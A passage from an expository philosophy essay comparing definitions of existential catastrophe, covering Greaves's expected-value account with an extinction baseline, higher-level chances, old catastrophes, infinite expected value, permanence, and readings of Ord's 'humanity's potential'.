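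A coarser description of the system records only A when the number is in the lower half and B when it is in the upper half. The same history is then A, A, B, B, A. When the current letter is A, the next will be A if the number is in the lowest quarter and B if it is in the second quarter. Even a complete record of past letters is compatible with either continuation. At this level of description, the system behaves like a series of fair coin tosses.

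List and Pivato also show how chance at a higher level differs from ignorance. Before a gambler throws two dice, the chance of a double one is 1/36. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the chance is either 0 or 1, but an onlooker who can't see them should still put the probability at 1/36. Secret Lock-in resembles the dice behind the screen, because the takeover has already settled that the regime will last and the discovery only lets the public see it.

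With objective chances, "brings about" can mean a change over time. Greaves compares expected value at an earlier date with expected value at a later one, and if a large fraction has been lost, an existential catastrophe occurred in between. In Secret Lock-in, the objective chance of recovery collapses at the takeover and does not change when the public finds out, so only the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, regardless of what anyone believes or how they describe it.

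It is difficult to choose which theory should supply the probabilities. Chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences are all higher-level than microphysics, and they can assign different chances to the same event. Suppose a political theory gives a dictator's regime a 5% chance of ever falling, but the dictator has an undetected heart condition and will soon die, and no successor could hold the regime together. A theory that includes the heart condition would give the regime a very high chance of falling. The dictator's takeover would therefore count as an existential catastrophe under the political theory, but only as a few bad years under the medical one.

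Greaves sees two ways to keep the approach. One level of description might be privileged for this purpose, or "existential catastrophe" might be relative to a level. She finds both plausible at first sight but says that either would need more work. List and Pivato's theory fits the relative reading better, because they hold that a chance is always a chance at some level and don't claim that any level is itself objective.

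### Catastrophes that everyone already knows about

Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem, which Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. In 2023, someone asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Their evidence already includes the takeover, so its probability is 1, and supposing that it happened, whether by conditioning or imaging, doesn't reduce expected value. The definition therefore seems to imply that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

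Greaves offers two replies. One is to make the verdict relative to the evidence available at a given time. Relative to the evidence of 2023, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe. But when people ask whether it *was* one, they mean relative to the evidence available before it happened, or before it became inevitable, and on that evidence the loss of expected value was enormous.

Her other reply is that philosophers of science face the same puzzle and have not given up on evidence because of it. On the Bayesian view, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. But astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, and a fact that is already certain can't raise the probability of anything. Greaves reasons that since the anomaly obviously supports the theory, this "problem of old evidence" must have some adequate solution,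 and a similar one should work for old catastrophes. This shows that the problem is probably not fatal, but doesn't solve it. The reply about times is more useful because it specifies which probabilities to use.

Higher-level chances avoid the problem because the chance of recovery fell in 2010, and nothing people learn later changes that. Greaves still leans towards evidential probabilities with counterfactual imaging, because she finds it "unhelpfully complicated" to have to specify a level of description. She says it is somewhat unclear which option is better, and grants that readers could reasonably choose the chances if they are less bothered by this complication or more bothered by the problem of old catastrophes.

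Greaves's reason for preferring evidential probabilities is not strong, because they are relative too. In Secret Lock-in, expected value is 45 on the public's evidence but 0 on the inner circle's. Greaves accepts this and leaves open whose evidence counts, suggesting it might be the speaker's or perhaps that of humanity as a whole. Evidential probabilities therefore require specifying a person and a time, which are usually easy to name, while the alternative requires specifying a level of description.

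### Judging by how things turn out

Another option is to drop the word "expected" from the definition. On the ex post definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *value* of humanity's future, judged by what actually happens. This avoids the bad-news objection, since finding a comet doesn't make the future worse. Assessing existential risk still requires probabilities. If a certain kind of takeover would very probably ruin the future, preventing it still reduces the risk.

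The drawback is that nobody can be sure at the time that an existential catastrophe has happened. After the takeover in Example B, with its 5% chance of escape, people could say only that there was a 95% chance that one had happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord objected to the same uncertainty in Bostrom's definition, but it is less troubling here, because calling the takeover "probably a catastrophe" is clear enough and gives people every reason to prevent it.

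The ex post definition also applies to events that look harmless. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the resulting people establishes a permanent world dictatorship. Helping that person brought about the loss of most of humanity's future, so it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but possibly just correct. This classification gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, since not helping is equally likely to lead to disaster by another unpredictable route.

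One way to exclude the road-crossing is to require that a catastrophe contain its own harm, as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami contained the deaths of the people it drowned. The road-crossing would then cause a catastrophe without being one. But most of the harm in an existential catastrophe lies in the long future it spoils, so this requirement would also exclude totalitarian takeovers and even extinction. Another way is to require that the chain from event to loss be reasonably predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions. This excludes the road-crossing and keeps the takeover, but as Greaves observes, a definition based on predictable losses is already close to one based on expected value.

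Probabilities may also come back in when we measure how much value was lost because of an event, since we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the takeover in Example B, humanity would have kept its 60% chance of a flourishing future. If there is no fact about whether it would have got that future, the obvious measure of what it lost is the average, 60, which is an expected value.

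## How is the loss measured, and does "potential" do better?

The takeover in Example B reduces expected value from 60 to 3, a loss of 95%. That percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose that happy aliens who have no contact with us live elsewhere in the universe, and that their future is worth 1,000. If "expected value" covers everything of value anywhere, the takeover reduces it from 1,060 to 1,003. The loss is still 57 points, but only about 5% of the total. The takeover would no longer be an existential catastrophe, merely because of aliens it doesn't affect.

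### Extinction as the zero point

Greaves solves this by measuring the loss against the expected value "of the future of humanity", which she defines as the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(event) > α × [E(now) − E(extinction)],

where E(event) and E(extinction) are the expected values on the supposition that the event or the extinction occurs, and α is the threshold, say 90%. With the aliens included, extinction would leave 1,000, so the bracket is 1,060 − 1,000 = 60. The takeover costs 57 of those 60 points, which is 95% again. The aliens' 1,000 points cancel out, and so would any other constant, because the formula contains only differences.

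The extinction baseline also allows for fates worse than extinction. If a takeover led to a future of misery worth −30, the loss would be 90 points, or 150% of the original 60.

But the baseline works only if extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that people dispute this. In some theories of population ethics, an event's value depends mainly on how it affects particular people, and it is unclear how bad these theories imply extinction would be. Other theories give preventing suffering such priority over creating happiness that early extinction might be no loss. And some people think other species would be better off without us.

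Suppose someone in this last group puts the expected value of the world's future at 60 with humanity and 80 without. Humanity's future is then worth −20, so with a 90% threshold, any event that causes a loss greater than −18 points counts as an existential catastrophe. That includes an event that changes nothing and one that improves the future by 10 points.

Greaves concludes that people who think extinction would not be bad need a different benchmark. They probably still want the concept of existential catastrophe, since they are likely to regard a totalitarian takeover as one. For those who object to humanity's effects on animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of human lives. She leaves the other cases open because the right benchmark depends on why extinction would not be bad.

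Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also use two reference values to measure the harm an AI agent does. The first is the value expected if nobody deploys the agent. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world with its blocks arranged at random. This second value has the same role as the value of extinction in Greaves's formula, and like extinction, such a course of events is bad but not the worst possible outcome.

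### Tiny chances and infinite values

Even with the zero point settled, one remote possibility can make up most of the expected value. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the definition would count it as a catastrophe to lose a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future worth 1,000,000 when the future would otherwise be worth 100. The person who replied agreed that it would.

That reply assumes that one future can be 10,000 times as good as another that is already good. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives. Their common-sense intuition is that no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. One way to accommodate the intuition is to put an upper limit on value. If the unlikely better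 future were worth only 200, expected value would be 100.1, and losing the chance of that future would reduce it by about 0.1%. So someone can keep definition (iii) and still deny that this event is a catastrophe.

Another option is to change how probabilities count. Greaves uses expected value because it is the standard measure of an uncertain prospect, but says that people who prefer another decision theory can substitute its measure throughout. Someone who thinks very small probabilities deserve less weight could use a measure that discounts them.

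If value has no upper limit, expected value may not be finite. Sandberg raised this problem in a blog post about the 2015 definitions. It arises when the probabilities of better and better futures shrink too slowly to offset their growing value. Suppose the future has a 1/2 chance of being worth 2, a 1/4 chance of being worth 4, a 1/8 chance of being worth 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. An event that halved the value of every one of these futures would leave the expected value infinite, so we couldn't calculate what fraction had been lost.

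Sandberg's example was the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails on both sides that it has no average. Cutting off its upper half removes every outcome better than the middle one. This clearly makes the prospects worse, but the distribution has no finite average before or after the cut.

Sandberg suggested comparing the whole distributions by stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if, for every level of value, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. In the halving example, the chance of a future worth at least 4 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the chance of one worth at least 8 falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and no level becomes more likely to be reached. The old prospects dominate the new ones, so the event has made things worse.

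Dominance can show that there has been a loss, but not how large it is. The prospects before the takeover in Example B dominate those afterwards, but they would also dominate the prospects under a regime with a 90% chance of escape, which hardly anyone would call an existential catastrophe. Dominance also leaves many pairs of prospects unranked. An even chance of 100 or 0 offers a better chance of reaching 100 than a guaranteed 40 does, but a worse chance of reaching 40. Sandberg noted that many other kinds of stochastic ordering exist and that the right choice probably depends on the kind of value involved. To define a catastrophe, one would still need a rule for when a loss is large.

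### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Definition (iii) dropped Bostrom's word "permanent", but Greaves puts it back because of a case she calls Short-lived Astronomical Suffering. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century whose lives are unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live from 2200 onwards. But they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal.

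If the normal future is worth 60 and the tortured lives are worth −57, expected value falls to 3, as in Example B. Definition (iii) therefore counts the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests excluding it because no realistic danger is like this, although it would be no less terrible. The dangers that concern people would make the whole of humanity's future worse. Adding "permanent" to the definition focuses attention on those dangers but makes the definition more complicated and narrower.

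Greaves says this makes the definition more descriptive, since "permanent" refers to the shape of a loss as well as its size. She reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord each suggested to her that a *purely* descriptive definition might have advantages, such as being easier to use in scientific settings that discourage value judgements. She was not convinced, and pointed out that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are based on extinction.

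Greaves finally prefers a definition on which an existential catastrophe causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The fraction is relative to the extinction baseline, the probabilities are evidential, and counterfactual imaging determines what the event causes.

Greaves can't mean that a "permanent" loss must actually last forever. That reading would revive the puzzle of Example B, because an escape would again mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. She discusses a nearly identical case, Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch, in which the chance of overthrowing the regime is about 1%. If the escape happens, she says, we might describe what happened as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. That description would make no sense if the escape cancelled the catastrophe.

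In a footnote, Greaves distinguishes two tests for permanence. If we always count value from the 2020s onwards, the sadist's act is a permanent loss too, because nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the torture. If we instead check, for every later date, whether a large fraction of the value from *that* date onwards has been lost, the sadist's act is not a permanent loss, because the answer is no for dates after 2200.

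In Example B, the result of the second test depends on whose evidence we use. On the evidence of people who have just escaped, their future is as promising as ever, so the loss was temporary and the puzzle returns. On the evidence available before the takeover, the chance of a flourishing future if it happens is only 3% instead of 60%, however late the date from which we start counting, so the takeover counts as a permanent loss even if people later get lucky. Greaves's definition avoids the puzzle if we use the earlier evidence, as she does for old catastrophes, but the word "permanent" doesn't make this clear.

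Torres's case of a civilisation crippled for a billion years is harder to handle. If the civilisation is certain to recover fully, its future after recovering is as good as it would have been anyway, so the loss isn't permanent on Greaves's definition either, even if most of humanity's expected value lay in that billion years.

In a forum post on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo (2024) welcomed the word "permanent" and concluded from it that an asteroid that killed every human would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Greaves uses "humanity" as shorthand for all intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth, so the loss might be only temporary if another intelligent species later evolved. Grilo assumed that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and that the Earth would remain habitable for another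 billion years. The chance that no such species would evolve in time, making the catastrophe existential, is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

This estimate deserves little weight because it relies on how quickly intelligence evolved on Earth after the last mass extinction, and Hanson's lock-picking example showed why our own history is poor evidence about how hard such steps are. Still, anyone who adopts Greaves's definition has to estimate the chance of a successor species before counting human extinction as an existential catastrophe.

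### Ord's return to potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord returned to the word "potential", which he and Cotton-Barratt had replaced, and defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that the destruction need not be complete. It can leave room for minor kinds of flourishing or for "some remote chance of recovery", so the definition covers the takeover in Example B. Ord left the exact threshold vague but said that very little potential remains after any existential catastrophe. Aird thought readers might still take "destruction" to mean total destruction, and proposed "destruction of the vast majority" instead.

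Ord also deliberately left "potential" imprecise. He said that our potential depends on the set of futures open to humanity, but did not specify how. In a footnote he mentioned two possibilities: the value of the best open future, and the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy. He left the choice to later work.

Carlsmith loosely followed Ord but spoke of realistic trajectories instead of potential, so that a catastrophe is existential if it makes the paths that civilisation might realistically take far less valuable. Carlsmith considered using expected value but objected that, besides the problem of bad news, it requires a premise about how good the future looks now. Suppose an event would leave humanity with an expected value of 3. Someone who thinks the future is currently worth 60 will see a loss of 95%, while a pessimist who thinks it is worth only 4 will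 see a loss of 25%. They could agree about what the event would do and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's wording avoids this disagreement if the optimist and the pessimist agree on which trajectories are realistic. But then they need to decide how probable a trajectory has to be to count as realistic, and whether a 5% chance of escape from the regime in Example B is enough. Greaves makes the same point about any attempt to separate "live" possibilities from "bare" ones, arguing that for this purpose the distinction has to depend on probabilities. Carlsmith, like Ord, left these issues unresolved.

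### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves tries to make "potential" precise in three ways. The simplest is to define it as the value of the best future that remains possible. Potential can then never rise, because a future that was impossible earlier can't become possible later. Greaves doubts that it would ever fall either, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Even if we set such fanciful possibilities aside, this definition has a problem with Example B. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so humanity loses no potential.

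In the 2015 LessWrong discussion, one commenter credited Daniel Dewey with the related idea of defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available. The commenter thought this was doomed because an objective count of options would probably end up counting particles and the ways of arranging them, which isn't what anyone cares about.

Greaves's next reading accounts for probabilities by identifying potential with expected value. On this reading, the takeover reduces humanity's potential from 60 to 3, but the definition is again the kind that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed.

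The remaining reading, the second in Ord's footnote, defines potential as expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best possible policy. It has some appeal because it distinguishes losing an opportunity from wasting one. A free but careless civilisation could have a low expected value and still have great potential. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because we *don't* expect humanity to act well afterwards. The dictators in Example B are human too, and if humanity followed the best policy they would give up power, so this reading would miss the catastrophe. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he says that jumping out of a window is "open" to him, even though he won't do it.

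One could repair this reading by assuming good behaviour only from the regime's subjects. If their best strategy gave them a 10% chance of escape instead of 5%, their potential would still be far below what it was before the takeover. But one would have to decide in each case whose choices to idealise and whose to predict, and defining the loss in terms of "humanity's potential" doesn't settle that.

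Greaves sees nothing wrong in principle with defining existential catastrophe by loss of potential, but concludes that the only tenable reading of "potential" is equivalent to expected value. She therefore finds it less confusing to use expected value directly. Her argument is convincing for Example B, where "potential" gives the right answer only if it depends on probabilities. It doesn't remove Carlsmith's difficulty, since the optimist and the pessimist still start from different estimates of the future's value.

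### Losses below the threshold

Whether we measure expected value or potential, an existential catastrophe has to destroy a large fraction of it. But smaller losses can matter more than a small existential risk. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons give terrorists a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. Governments could eliminate this risk by forming a strong world government, but doing so would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

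Let the future be worth 1 without the world government and 0 after extinction. If governments do nothing, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If they form the world government, its expected value is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Doing nothing is better by 0.04, although it leaves the existential risk in place. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who considered only existential risk would choose the world government.

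MacAskill and Assadi use this case against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Its "existential impact" comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, and its "trajectory impact" comes from changing how good the future will be if no such catastrophe occurs. The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, but Maxipok takes only the existential impact into account.

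Expected value ranks the two options correctly, so the case doesn't count against it. The mistake is using the threshold to judge what matters. Aird had already warned against this, classing smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes" and adding that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

Bostrom recognised the limitation too, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. MacAskill and Assadi argue that futures may well vary continuously. For example, if one person gained permanent control of the world, the resulting society could be anything from the best possible to the worst, depending on what that person wanted.
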